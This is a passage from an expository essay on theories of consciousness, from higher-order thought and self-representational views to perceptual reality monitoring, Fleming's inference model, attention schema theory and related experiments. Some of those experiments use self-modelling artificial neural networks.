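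They also appeal to wine tasting. Two wines may taste the same to a beginner until she learns words for their flavours. Rosenthal thinks the new concepts let her have more precise thoughts about her taste experiences, and that these thoughts change what the experiences are like. If thoughts can make an experience richer, perhaps they can also make a state into an experience. A good objection in the Stanford entry is that a word like "oaky" describes the wine, not the experience of tasting it. The example shows that learning concepts can change experience, but these may be concepts for things in the world rather than for experiences.

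The main objection to this version is that it seems to require too much thinking. If Maria looks down on a city from a tall building, she seems to experience trees, roads, moving cars and hundreds of colours all at once. She would need either a separate thought about each of these perceptions or a few very complicated thoughts about all of them. Carruthers argued that this would use much of the brain to repeat information it already has, for no obvious purpose.

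Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that people experience less detail than they suppose. Maria may be aware of a dense group of trees at the edge of her vision but not of each tree's shape and colour, in which case a single thought about the group would be enough. People are often surprised by how little they can make out away from the centre of their vision, and change blindness also suggests that they take in less than they think. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that nobody knows how much of the brain a single thought uses, so critics cannot yet show that there would be too many thoughts for the brain to hold.

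The reply is fairly strong for the edge of Maria's vision, but weaker for what she is attending to. A person absorbed in the colours and brushwork of a Van Gogh painting seems to experience far more than she could describe, even within a small area. Rosenthal could say that a simple thought such as "I am seeing a mass of detail" makes it seem to her that she sees it all. That would explain the impression of detail without requiring an equally detailed thought, but it would commit him to the view that much of the detail she seems to experience is not part of her experience.

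### A thought that Maria could have

Carruthers proposed a theory that requires fewer higher-order thoughts. On his account, Maria's perception on Tuesday was conscious because it entered a short-term memory store from which it could cause higher-order thoughts, whether or not it caused any. Her whole view of the city can be in the store at once without her brain producing a thought about every part of it.

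Carruthers still had to explain how merely being available could give a perception a feel. He turned to consumer semantics, the theory that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems in the mind can do with it. In experiments that illustrate the idea, a camera's picture is turned into a pattern of touches on a blind person's back or tongue. At first people feel only tickling, but after they have controlled the camera for a while, it seems to them that objects are moving towards them in space. The pattern of touches is the same, but the systems that plan and guide their movements now use it differently.

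In Maria's case, the relevant system is the one that understands minds. Because this system can treat her perception of red as an experience, Carruthers argued, the perception comes to represent both red and an experience of red. That gives it a subjective side without any inner scanner. It also rules out a mismatch in which a perception of red seems orange, because the higher-order content depends on the first-order content. However, the argument works only if consumer semantics is true. Many philosophers think that what a state represents depends entirely on what causes it, so they would say that Maria's perception still represents only red.

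Rosenthal's main objection to Carruthers's theory is that being disposed to think about a state doesn't make anyone aware of it, just as being disposed to see something isn't seeing it. Weisberg and Rosenthal ask readers whether they can feel their left foot. Most people can as soon as they try, so they were disposed to notice the feeling all along, but it may well not have been conscious until then. In his 2026 article, Rosenthal adds that a person would not be able to tell a disposition to have a thought from an actual unconscious thought. Theorists therefore can't use introspection to decide between his theory and Carruthers's, and have to compare them on other grounds.

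One reply borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People know that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, although most have never considered it, so in a sense dispositions can make people aware of things. This reply is too weak, because there is nothing it is like to know about the zebras before the question comes up. Consumer semantics gives Carruthers a better answer. If it is true, Maria's perception already represents an experience of red, and the disposition is only what gives it that content. He can also say that the feeling in a reader's foot was conscious before the question only if it was already in the memory store.

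But on Carruthers's theory, a perception becomes conscious because of the systems that can use it, and he then has to explain why these must include a system for thinking about minds. First-order theorists such as Michael Tye also think that conscious perceptions are the ones available to influence beliefs and desires, but their theories don't require any thoughts about experience. Jehle and Kriegel objected in 2006 that Carruthers's theory has the same problem as first-order theories, because both explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states by what the states are ready to do.

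Carruthers eventually accepted first-order theories, and his *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017) defends them against his own earlier arguments. He had argued that they could not explain how people recognise their own experiences directly, and that they could describe but not really explain the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. "Neither argument now seems to me to have been successful," he wrote (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Carruthers’s First-Order Representationalism*). He also cited extensive evidence that people have conscious experiences when their brains broadcast first-order perceptions to many systems at once, and he thought first-order theories accommodated this evidence most easily.

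The evidence about broadcasting can't have been Carruthers's whole reason for the change, because his old theory would also lead one to expect broadcasting. It is one way perceptions could become available to higher-order thought. In a blog post, *2. The Global Workspace*, he says that such evidence strictly shows only what accompanies phenomenal consciousness, not what it is. More importantly, he no longer saw anything for higher-order content to explain. If broadcasting is enough, a theory that also requires a system for thinking about minds is needlessly complicated. According to the Stanford entry, however, he still prefers the dispositional theory to Rosenthal's.

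### Where is the experience?

Richard Brown keeps the higher-order representation but changes which state is conscious. In his view, set out at length in a 2025 book, Maria's representation of herself as seeing red has a feel on Tuesday, while her perception of red has no feel on either day. He calls this HOROR theory, for "higher-order representation of a representation".

If the higher-order state alone determines how things seem to Maria, she could seem to see red without having any perception of red. Rosenthal would then have to say that her conscious state is a perception that doesn't exist. Brown makes the change to avoid this result, identifying her conscious state with the higher-order state, which does exist.

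Weisberg and Rosenthal object that Brown's theory gets pain wrong. Conscious pain is among the clearest cases of experience, but on Brown's theory there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Brown could reply that the person suffers just as much, and that the ordinary phrase "feeling pain" doesn't specify which mental state has the feel. Weisberg and Rosenthal allow that the disagreement may be about words.

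A more serious difficulty is that Brown has no higher-order mechanism to explain why the higher-order state itself has a feel. For Rosenthal, Maria's perception is conscious because she is aware of it. Brown can't say this about her higher-order state, since she is usually unaware of being in it. He thinks a state can be phenomenally conscious even if its subject isn't aware of being in it, so he gives up the transitivity principle for the kind of consciousness he wants to explain. That means he also can't use the argument from awareness, and he needs some other reason to think the experience belongs to the higher-order state, such as evidence that what people experience can change while their first-order perceptions stay the same.

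## Can a conscious state represent itself?

Rosenthal and Brown both assume that Maria's perception of the red light and her thought about it are separate states. Other philosophers think that a conscious state represents itself, and they usually begin from a regress. Three claims together produce it:

1. A state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it.
2. That awareness is itself a conscious state.
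3. That awareness is separate from the state it is about.

If all three claims are true, Maria's conscious perception of the light requires a second conscious state, which requires a third, and so on. Nobody has infinitely many mental states at once, so at least one claim is false. Dretske rejected the first. Rosenthal rejects the second because he thinks the thought about the perception is usually unconscious.

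Franz Brentano rejected the third claim in 1874. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, he thought that a person who hears a melody and is aware of hearing it is in a single mental state with two objects. The sound is the primary object, and the hearing itself is the secondary one.

Rosenthal's answer stops the regress, but phenomenologists, who study experience as people live through it, object that it leaves consciousness unexplained. If neither the perception nor the thought about it is conscious by itself, they don't see why the thought should make the perception conscious. Brentano's answer avoids this objection, but he needs to explain how a mental state can represent itself.

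### One state with two contents

On the simplest theory, Maria's perception and her awareness of it are the same state, which represents both the red light and itself. Self-reference is not a problem in general, since the sentence "This sentence has five words" is about itself and the self-printing program contains its own full text. But words refer to things by convention, and Maria's perception doesn't get its meaning that way.

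The usual causal account of representation also fails to explain how a state could represent itself. As Kriegel (2007) points out in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, a state can't cause itself.

Perhaps the answer depends on what a state can do, much as Carruthers thought. Maria's perception might represent itself because it is ready to produce reports such as "I see red". The philosopher Levine considers this option in a review of Kriegel's 2009 book and replies that first-order theorists already explain consciousness by what perceptions are ready to do. Saying that the perception also represents itself would add nothing to their explanation.

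Robert Van Gulick nevertheless defends a theory of this kind. He thinks a perception becomes conscious when it joins a "higher-order global state", which makes it available to many systems in the brain. These systems have adapted to treat it as a perception with a certain content, so they don't need the separate thought "I am seeing red". In *Consciousness and Self-awareness*, Van Gulick (2022) argues that this implicit self-awareness is a pervasive feature of the states that form when the brain shares information so widely.

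Van Gulick's theory seems to rule out error, because there is no second representation that could misdescribe the first. Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, accepts this but objects that being available is only a disposition, like being fragile, whereas a conscious pain seems to be actually happening. Carruthers's theory faces the same objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories replies that it would count equally against any theory that explains consciousness by representation and function, including first-order theories.

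Picciuto has another objection to Carruthers's theory, which may also apply to Van Gulick's. The systems that use a perception could misuse it. If they treated a perception of red as an experience of orange, its two contents would disagree after all.

### Two parts of one state

Kriegel prefers a theory on which a conscious state has two parts. He compares it to being glad that the weather is nice. Nobody can be glad about this without believing it, and the belief is part of the gladness rather than a separate mental act. Similarly, he thinks, a person's awareness of seeing red is part of their conscious experience of red.

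To allow for causation, Kriegel suggests that one part of a conscious state represents the other. Maria's perception of the light causes an awareness of that perception, and the two together make up her conscious state. This sounds like Rosenthal's theory, except that Kriegel uses "conscious state" for the two parts together, while Rosenthal uses it only for the perception.

Kriegel answers by distinguishing a mere sum from a complex. A molecule is a complex because separating its atoms destroys it, even though all the atoms still exist. Similarly, he thinks Maria's perception and her awareness of it form a conscious state only if her brain integrates them.

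Kriegel models the link between a perception and the awareness of it on the way the visual system combines an object's features. Different areas of the brain process the colour, shape and motion of a tennis ball, but a player sees a single ball. On one hypothesis, the brain binds these features when the relevant groups of neurons fire within milliseconds of each other. He suggests that a similar process could bind the perception and the awareness.

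Rocco Gennaro's "wide intrinsicality view" also treats a conscious state as a perception together with a thought about it. Kriegel interpreted this as a mere sum, united only by Gennaro's decision to count the two as one, but Gennaro replied that he meant a complex. Gennaro also thinks the thought is unconscious, so he combines Brentano's answer to the regress with Rosenthal's. Kriegel finds it hard to understand how a conscious state could have an unconscious part. He argues that if a part of a state can be conscious at all, it is presumably because it belongs to a conscious state.

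Kriegel uses an imaginary case from the philosopher Charles Siewert to argue that the parts of a conscious state must be integrated. A woman with blindsight learns to prompt herself to judge what is in her blind area, and to make further judgements about those judgements. She may therefore have an unconscious perception of an X and a judgement about that perception, without consciously seeing the X. If the perception and judgement only had to exist together, her perception would be conscious. Kriegel says it isn't, because her brain has not integrated the two. But the case gives no independent evidence for this explanation. Rosenthal could say instead that her perception stays unconscious because she inferred that she had it.

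Kriegel also thinks his theory is better than Rosenthal's at explaining why people seem to be directly aware of their experiences. On Rosenthal's theory, a state is conscious only if the person's awareness of it does not seem to her to come from an inference. The philosopher Bernard Kobes imagined that training or surgery makes someone conscious of the inference that leads to her thought "I am seeing red". Rosenthal's theory implies that her perception would then stop being conscious, which is hard to believe. Kriegel avoids this result by making the awareness part of the conscious state, so that nothing comes between them. However, on his theory some process still leads from Maria's perception to her awareness of it. He can deny that this process comes between her and a conscious state only because he thinks there is no conscious state until the process has finished.

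### Can the parts disagree?

A higher-order thought can misdescribe a perception, or describe one that doesn't exist. Many philosophers adopt a self-representational theory partly to rule out the second error, since a state that represents itself must at least exist.

If a conscious state has two parts, though, one could misrepresent the other. Suppose Maria's brain binds a perception of green to an awareness of seeing yellow. Picciuto points out that neurons can fire in step whether or not the contents they represent match. In his 2009 book, Kriegel says the awareness determines what the experience is like, so Maria's experience would be of yellow. But then it is unclear what her perception of green contributes.

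Levine thinks the missing perception is a problem for Kriegel too. If the awareness occurs by itself, Kriegel can say there is no integrated state and therefore no conscious state. But if the awareness determines how things seem to Maria, they should seem the same to her whether or not the perception is there.

Gennaro requires the thought to match the perception. If the perception is missing or the thought misdescribes it, the relevant conscious state does not occur. This rules out conscious mismatches by definition, but Picciuto objects that Gennaro describes no mechanism to stop a perception of a circle from combining with a thought about seeing a square.

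Picciuto's own solution uses quotation. When someone writes that "snow" has four letters, her sentence contains the word it is about. Picciuto thinks a conscious state has a similar structure, with a concept such as "experience" serving as the quotation marks around the perception itself. In his dissertation, *Consciousness and Mental Quotation*, he describes the higher-order state as enveloping the perception. David Papineau used the idea in 2002 to explain how people think about their experiences, but Picciuto uses it to explain what makes those experiences conscious. Sam Coleman proposed a similar theory in 2015.

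Quotation rules out both kinds of error. If Maria's perception is of green, her conscious state quotes green, and if she has no perception, there is nothing to quote. People can still make mistakes about what they sense. Someone who expects cola and sips orange juice may find the taste unpleasant, but Picciuto thinks the mistake affects the first-order perception before it becomes conscious.

Picciuto's guarantee is better than Gennaro's because it follows from the structure of the state. But quoting something accurately doesn't require understanding it. Someone who knows no Finnish can copy a Finnish word between quotation marks. Picciuto therefore still has to explain how containing a perception of green makes Maria aware of seeing green. He could say that the perception supplies the greenness and quoting it supplies the awareness. A first-order theorist would then ask why the perception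 needs quoting if it can already inform everything Maria says and does.

### Awareness without an object

Jean-Paul Sartre imagined a man counting the cigarettes in a case. The man is paying attention to the cigarettes and may not be thinking about himself. But if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre concluded that the man had been aware of counting all along, without attending to it. Phenomenologists call this pre-reflective self-awareness.

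Edmund Husserl, Sartre and more recently Dan Zahavi agree with Brentano that awareness of an experience belongs to that experience and is not a second state. But they deny that an experience is its own object, even a secondary one. An object appears to someone, so being aware of an object separates what appears from the person it appears to. Zahavi thinks this makes awareness of objects a bad model for how people are aware of their own experiences.

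Husserl connected this awareness with the way people experience time. When a listener hears the second note of a melody, she still has a sense of the first note as just past, or the notes would not sound like a melody. On his account, she also retains a sense of having just heard the first note, and so is aware of her listening while she listens. If she then reflects on her listening, she makes it an object, but the reflection comes slightly late and may change the experience.

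If the phenomenologists are right, people's basic awareness of their experiences differs in kind from every sort of inspection. Armstrong's inner scanner and Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts can both get a mental state wrong because they take it as an object. On the phenomenologists' view, pre-reflective awareness has no such object, so people's mistakes about their own minds would come from reflection.

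But Sartre's example doesn't show this. The robot could run a program for counting cigarettes and, when asked, report the program's name. It would answer at once, but nobody would conclude that it had been aware of counting beforehand. Similarly, the man may answer quickly just because he set out to count.

Kriegel objects that awareness without an object is too mysterious to accept except as a last resort. But he admits that our awareness of our own experience is much more intimate than the ordinary relation between a representation and what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenology therefore questions how much he and the phenomenologists disagree. Still, Kriegel hopes to explain this awareness by finding a brain process that produces it, whereas the phenomenologists treat it as a basic feature of any experience.

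### Remembering having seen

Indian philosophers had a similar dispute many centuries earlier. Dignāga, a Buddhist philosopher who lived around 500 CE, argued that every cognition is aware of itself. His best-known argument is about memory. Someone who saw a blue pot yesterday can remember both the pot and seeing it. People can remember only what they have experienced, so she must have experienced the seeing at the time.

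Dignāga then used a regress to argue that the seeing was aware of itself. If she had needed a second cognition to experience the first, she could later remember the second too, so she would have needed a third to experience that, and so on. He added that the mind could then never move on to another object.

Philosophers of the Nyāya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, replied that the first cognition reveals only the pot. A second cognition, which they called an "after-cognition", can then reveal the seeing through an inner sense. They denied that this leads to a regress, because a cognition can reveal its object without itself being revealed, so the series can end when the person looks at something else.

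This is much like Rosenthal's way of stopping the regress, but the Nyāya philosophers gave the second cognition a smaller role. In their view, the first cognition makes the person aware of the pot even if no after-cognition follows. The after-cognition makes her aware that she saw the pot, so the theory is closer to a combination of Dretske's and Armstrong's.

The weakest step in Dignāga's argument is the claim that people can remember seeing something only if they experienced the seeing at the time. A photograph shows what was in front of the camera, but anyone can use it to work out roughly where the camera stood. Maria may likewise remember how a red light looked from the driver's seat and infer that she saw it, so quickly that she seems to remember the seeing too. Śāntideva, a later Buddhist who rejected self-aware cognition, suggested that remembering an object brings the experience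 of it to mind by association. If so, the seeing didn't have to be aware of itself, and Maria didn't need an after-cognition at the time either.

### One state or two?

Levine's main objection is that calling two states one state does not make them one. When the visual system binds red and square, it produces a single representation of a red square. But in Kriegel's theory, one part of a conscious state represents a tomato, and the other represents the perception of the tomato. If the parts keep these separate contents, there seem to be two states. If their contents merge completely, there is one state, but Kriegel still has to explain how it could represent itself. Levine says this replaces the mystery of consciousness with the mystery of how distinct things can be one.

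The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories suggests how the contents might merge. Someone looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit may at first see only curved lines. When she applies the concept of a rabbit, the lines seem to have a front and a back, and she has one perception of a rabbit-shaped figure. Perhaps applying the concept of experience to a perception also produces a single state, which represents both the rabbit and her experience of it. But it is less clear how the concept of experience could combine with the lines in this way, because it describes her perception, while the concept of a rabbit describes what is on the page and so could easily change how the page looks.

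Kriegel's theory differs substantively from Rosenthal's. If Maria had both the perception and the thought but her brain failed to integrate them, her perception could be conscious on Rosenthal's theory but not on Kriegel's. Kriegel also expects an integrated state to have effects that the two parts would not have separately, so experimenters could in principle test for integration.

Levine doubts that integration gives Kriegel what he wanted from a single state. Kriegel wanted Maria to be aware of her awareness as well as of her perception, but the second part of the state directly represents only the first. Kriegel replies that the second part indirectly represents the whole state, just as a picture of the front of a house represents the house. Levine answers that someone who sees the front of a house may think of the whole house without the back appearing to her. Similarly, an indirect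 representation of Maria's awareness would not make that awareness appear to her. If Levine is right, integration may still matter for consciousness, but it doesn't solve the problem that led Kriegel to combine the two states.

### Looking for the background awareness

Kriegel holds that people's awareness of their own conscious states is itself conscious, because he thinks they can find it in their experience. Someone typing at a desk sees the words on the screen clearly and is also dimly aware of envelopes beside the keyboard. Kriegel thinks she is aware of her own seeing in a similarly peripheral way, and that introspection moves her attention to it. In his view, this background awareness accompanies every conscious experience.

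Gennaro says that when he is absorbed in assembling a bookcase or watching a film, it is hard to make sense of a constant background awareness of himself, and that such awareness is at least not as obvious as peripheral vision. The disagreement is hard to settle, because anyone who checks for this awareness is no longer just watching the film. People can test peripheral vision by moving objects at the edge of someone's view and asking what changed, but they can't change her awareness of her seeing in the same way while leaving everything else as it was.

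Kriegel argues that if the awareness were unconscious, people would have no way of knowing that all their experiences have it. They couldn't learn this by introspection, he says, because they introspect only a few of their experiences, and introspecting might create the awareness they find. Levine replies that finding it in every experience they introspect would be good evidence that the rest have it too. He also denies that introspection creates it, because on a higher-order theory introspection only makes people conscious of a second-order state that was already there.

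Levine's reply shows that a higher-order theorist can explain how people know about the awareness without making it always conscious. But it assumes that the second-order state was there before they looked, which a first-order theorist denies. Introspection can't settle this disagreement, because looking for the state may create it, as opening a fridge turns on the light.

Phenomenologists make a weaker claim about what people should find. Critics have suggested that infants, meditators or people with certain disorders may have experiences that do not seem to be theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenology replies that pre-reflective awareness needn't include any thought or feeling of owning an experience. It may be only the first-personal way in which every experience is present to whoever has it. Exceptions to this claim are much harder to find, and Gennaro's absorption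 in a film is not one. But a first-order theorist can agree that Maria's experiences are present to her in a way they are not to her brother, and still deny that those experiences represent themselves.

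## What do self-model and signal-monitoring theories add?

Kriegel and Rosenthal disagree about how a conscious state comes to be represented, but neither says much about what the representation is for. Maria could brake at a red light without being aware of her own perception. Other theorists start with a practical problem that a brain could solve by tracking its own activity, then ask whether solving it would also produce experience, or at least the belief that one has it.

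### Telling perception from imagination

Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through her front door can imagine turning it. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that this works because imagination reuses the visual system, which has already learned how objects move. A separate system for imagination would have to duplicate all that knowledge. Copying only the current image would not be enough, because a still image can't show how the couch would look as it turns. But sharing one system creates a risk that she will mistake the imagined couch for a real one.

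The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau built a theory of consciousness, perceptual reality monitoring, around this problem. Maria's visual areas are active when she sees a red light, when she imagines one, and also at random, because neurons are noisy. On Lau's theory, a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex classifies this activity as perception, imagination or noise. If it classifies a signal as perception, Maria seems to see a light in front of her. If it classifies the signal as imagination, she has a mental image, and if as noise, she experiences nothing. The mechanism only has to label the signal, and doesn't have to represent again that the light is red or round. Lau's theory therefore avoids Carruthers's objection that higher-order thoughts would use much of the brain to repeat information it already has.

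*The Generative Adversarial Brain* proposes that such a mechanism might also help the brain learn. Engineers sometimes train one network to produce fake images and another to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. A brain that could tell its own simulations from perceptions could improve its simulations in the same way.

In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a similar experiment online with about 270 people, who imagined tilted stripes while looking at flickering noise. On the last trial, faint real stripes appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. Each person had only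 one such trial, because people who know real stripes may appear start looking for them.

When the real stripes matched the imagined ones, 41 per cent of people judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25 per cent when the stripes did not match. This counts against the idea that the brain discounts what it is trying to imagine, since matching stripes should then have been harder to notice. People in the matching group who judged the stripes real also rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12 against 2.16). In a second experiment, with 339 people, no stripes appeared, and those who thought they had seen some again reported more vivid imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and perceived signals add together, and that people judge the total to be real if it is strong enough.

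In 2025, Dijkstra and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people who were looking for faint diagonal lines while imagining lines at the same angle or a different one. The lines were there half the time. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising objects, predicted whether people would judge the lines real, even when they had only imagined them. Activity in the anterior insula rose along with activity in the fusiform gyrus. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the team thinks the fusiform gyrus produces a "reality signal" and the insula turns it into a yes-or-no judgment. The evidence is still correlational, because the team has not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real.

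People seem unable to tell when this process has misled them. In the two experiments of *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, participants were more likely to report seeing something if they were imagining it at the time, but they did not lower their confidence to allow for this, and in one experiment they became more confident.

These studies give good evidence that signal strength affects what people judge to be real, but weaker evidence about what makes a state conscious. A participant who correctly says that she only imagined the lines has still experienced a mental image. Lau holds that whether she experiences anything depends on whether the mechanism classes the signal as noise, and the studies did not test that.

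They also don't show that the brain has a dedicated mechanism for this. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026), part of a joint project to test rival theories, explains that Lau expects a special signal marking activity as real, while Fleming expects people to rely mainly on how vivid the activity is. Using two existing sets of brain scans, Ekhlasi and colleagues looked for regions that distinguish perceiving from imagining regardless of the object. They found candidates in the prefrontal, parietal and occipital cortex, but have not yet tested whether these regions register anything beyond vividness.

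### Seen or not seen

Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, tries to explain how people decide whether to say "I saw it". He assumes that the brain has a generative model of how things in the world produce sensory signals, which it can use in reverse to infer what probably caused a signal. One level of the model represents possible contents, such as an apple or an orange. Fleming adds a higher level with a single variable that represents only whether there is any content below. Its two values correspond to "seen" and "not seen", and they are the same for an apple as for an orange.

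Suppose Maria's visual system has one detector for left-tilted stripes and one for right-tilted stripes. In one of Fleming's simulations, left-tilted stripes produce average readings of 1.5 and 0.5, right-tilted stripes produce 0.5 and 1.5, and a blank screen produces 0.5 and 0.5. Individual readings vary randomly around these averages. How well a reading fits each possible cause is

L = exp(−d²/2)

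where d is the distance between the reading and that cause's average. If stripes and a blank screen are equally likely beforehand, and so are the two tilts, then

P(seen) = ½(L_left + L_right) / [½(L_left + L_right) + L_blank]

For two possible readings, this gives:

| Left and right detectors | L_left | L_right | L_blank | Probability of "seen" | Probability of left tilt, if there are stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
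| 1 and 0 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 41% | 73% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 73% | 50% |

With readings of 1 and 0, Maria would say she saw nothing, but if an experimenter made her guess the tilt, she would guess left and probably be right. This resembles blindsight. With readings of 2 and 2, she would say she saw something but have no idea which way it tilted.

"Seen" covers many different contents, while "not seen" covers only their absence. In Fleming's simulations, deciding that something was there therefore changed the lower level of the model more than deciding that nothing was. He suggests that this explains "ignition", the surge of activity across the front and sides of the brain that often occurs when people report seeing something. Global workspace theorists think the surge is the brain broadcasting the content to many systems.

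Fleming also expects the prefrontal cortex to represent the absence of a stimulus as actively as its presence, whereas on workspace theory it should be inactive when there is nothing to broadcast. He cites an experiment in which Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape had appeared. The monkeys did not learn which movement meant "present" until after a delay, so their earlier brain activity could not have been preparation for a particular movement. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons were active for "present" and "absent", with similar timing and strength. This supports Fleming's account of reports, but the monkeys had to give an answer when nothing appeared, so the neurons may have represented that answer rather than an experience of seeing nothing.

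An engineer could use the calculation in the table to decide whether there are stripes on a screen, so it is not obvious why it should count as monitoring a mental state. In Fleming's example, Maria is in a dark room and someone tells her there may have been a faint flash. Even if the activity in her visual areas is the same with her eyes open or shut, she can be sure she didn't see a flash if they were shut. Her conclusion about what she saw therefore depends on information about herself. But someone reading a camera's output also needs to know whether the lens cap is on. Fleming's model has a special subject, the state of Maria's own perception, but it uses ordinary inference, which makes it economical in Byrne's sense.

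Fleming mainly aims to explain reports of awareness. On a stronger version of his view, the inference to "seen" is also necessary for experience. It may not be sufficient, because a variable with two values can't determine what an experience is like, and the lower-level states must contribute too.

### A model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano points out that a brain with only a detailed model of an apple could answer questions about the apple's colour and shape, but could not answer "Are you aware of the apple?" He thinks people can answer that question because their brains also contain an attention schema, a simplified model of their own attention.

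Attention here means the process by which some signals influence the brain more than others. A model of it would help Maria control what she attends to, much as a model of her arm helps her reach. It would also help her predict other people, who usually act on whatever has their attention. The model can do both without any information about neurons. It describes attention as something inside Maria that takes hold of the apple, rather than as competition among signals. When she draws on this description, she says she is aware of the apple, and her awareness seems to her to have no physical parts. This is how Graziano explains why she believes she has experience. Fleming gives a model of attention a smaller role, as one source of information about whether she has seen something.

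*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched a spotlight move around a picture. The spotlight followed either a real person's recorded eye movements or the same positions in random order. Without any feedback, participants could tell the two apart better than chance. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people use overlapping brain systems to model their own attention and other people's. So people probably have a model of how attention normally moves. However, the spotlight experiment tested only how people judge someone else's attention, and even if people have such a model, it may not be what makes them think they are aware.

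Farrell and colleagues tested the social use of the schema in artificial networks. They trained networks to classify pictures, and trained some of them to also predict their own attention, meaning how strongly each part of a picture influenced the network's processing. They then recorded attention patterns from "sender" networks, scrambled half of the patterns, and retrained the last part of each "receiver" network to tell the genuine patterns from the scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

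| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging others, but had a much bigger effect on how easily others could judge it. In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Pairs earned an average reward of 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more pixels, apparently because its partner had become easier to predict. Networks with a schema were no better at classifying pictures, so the schema had not made them more capable in general.

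But networks with a schema not only predicted their attention but also had extra parts that switched some of it off, and the receivers received the pattern that remained. This sparser pattern may be easier to tell from a scrambled one whether or not the sender predicts its own attention. To rule this out, researchers would need to test networks that switch off some of their attention without predicting it. The experiments also test only what a schema is useful for, since the networks could not report having an experience or believing that they had one.

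### Becoming easier to predict

Premakumar and colleagues tested whether predicting itself changes a network. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, recognise objects in photographs, or judge whether a film review was favourable. Some networks also had to predict the activity of some of their own artificial neurons. Training reduced the total

error = w_c × (classification error) + w_s × (average squared gap between predicted and actual activity)

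where w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. A network that forecasts the weather can reduce its error only by forecasting better. A network that forecasts its own activity can also make that activity easier to forecast.

The self-predicting networks did become simpler. The connection strengths in their final layer were closer to zero, and an estimate of how many parameters they effectively used was lower. That estimate generally fell further as self-prediction counted for more, except in a few small networks that failed to learn their main task. Accuracy hardly changed for digits and photographs, and improved slightly for film reviews.

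The comparison networks had no second task, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting oneself simplifies a network more than other extra tasks would. The error measure also favours weak, steady activity, which is easy to predict. Still, the result shows that a self-modelling system can directly change what it is modelling. This is unusual but not unique to self-modelling, since someone can also tidy a kitchen so that it is easier to remember where things are.

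Farrell's experiments were one follow-up. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes another, in which a network predicts how its behaviour would change if part of its internal structure were altered. Outside researchers study networks by making similar alterations, but here the network itself learns from the results. Such self-knowledge would come from the same method an outsider uses and would differ only in who uses the evidence.

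### A model that doesn't look like a model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has a self in the sense of an inner thing that owns their experiences. A brain models the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts, and uses this model to control the organism's behaviour. The person can't introspect the processes that build the model, so she doesn't recognise it as a model. Metzinger calls such a model "transparent" because she seems to look straight through it at what it represents. She therefore takes herself to be directly in touch with a self.

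The rubber-hand illusion shows that people can be wrong about even the bodily part of this model. An experimenter strokes a rubber hand that the participant can see, while stroking the participant's own hidden hand in time with it. The participant often begins to feel that the rubber hand is hers, and the feeling can persist even though she knows it isn't.

Metzinger's account of why the self seems real is more convincing than his account of why there is experience. Someone having a lucid dream about a beach realises that her brain is producing the beach, but she still experiences it. So recognising a model as a model doesn't remove the experience, at least when the recognition comes from thinking about it. Metzinger can reply that the beach still looks like a beach to her, so most of the model remains transparent. He also holds that experience requires more than transparency, including a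 single integrated model of the world as it is now. But then he needs to explain why such a model should come with experience, and transparency alone doesn't explain this.

### A beautiful loop

In 2025, Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria published the "beautiful loop" theory. Like Fleming, they think of the brain as predicting its sensory signals and correcting itself when the predictions are wrong. To do this well, it also has to estimate how much to trust each signal. In fog, for example, Maria should rely less on her eyes. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that a conscious system also has a model of this whole process. The model forecasts how reliable the system's predictions will be at every level and feeds the forecasts back into those predictions. *The Awareness-First Theory* summarises the proposal as a loop that closes when the system's model includes itself.

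On this theory, self-monitoring helps a system adjust all its predictions together. Experience is supposed to arise when the system has a unified model of the world and information about that model circulates through the system.

*Consciousness in active inference* reports the general objection that explaining consciousness by prediction doesn't determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious. The loop is meant to narrow this down, but which systems qualify depends largely on how strictly one defines it. A weather service might check its own forecasts and adjust how much weight it gives to each station. If that isn't enough for experience, Laukkonen and colleagues must say how unified the model has to be and how far the information has to spread. A workspace theorist might then suspect that the spread of information matters, whether or not the information is about the system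 itself.

### Is experience an illusion?

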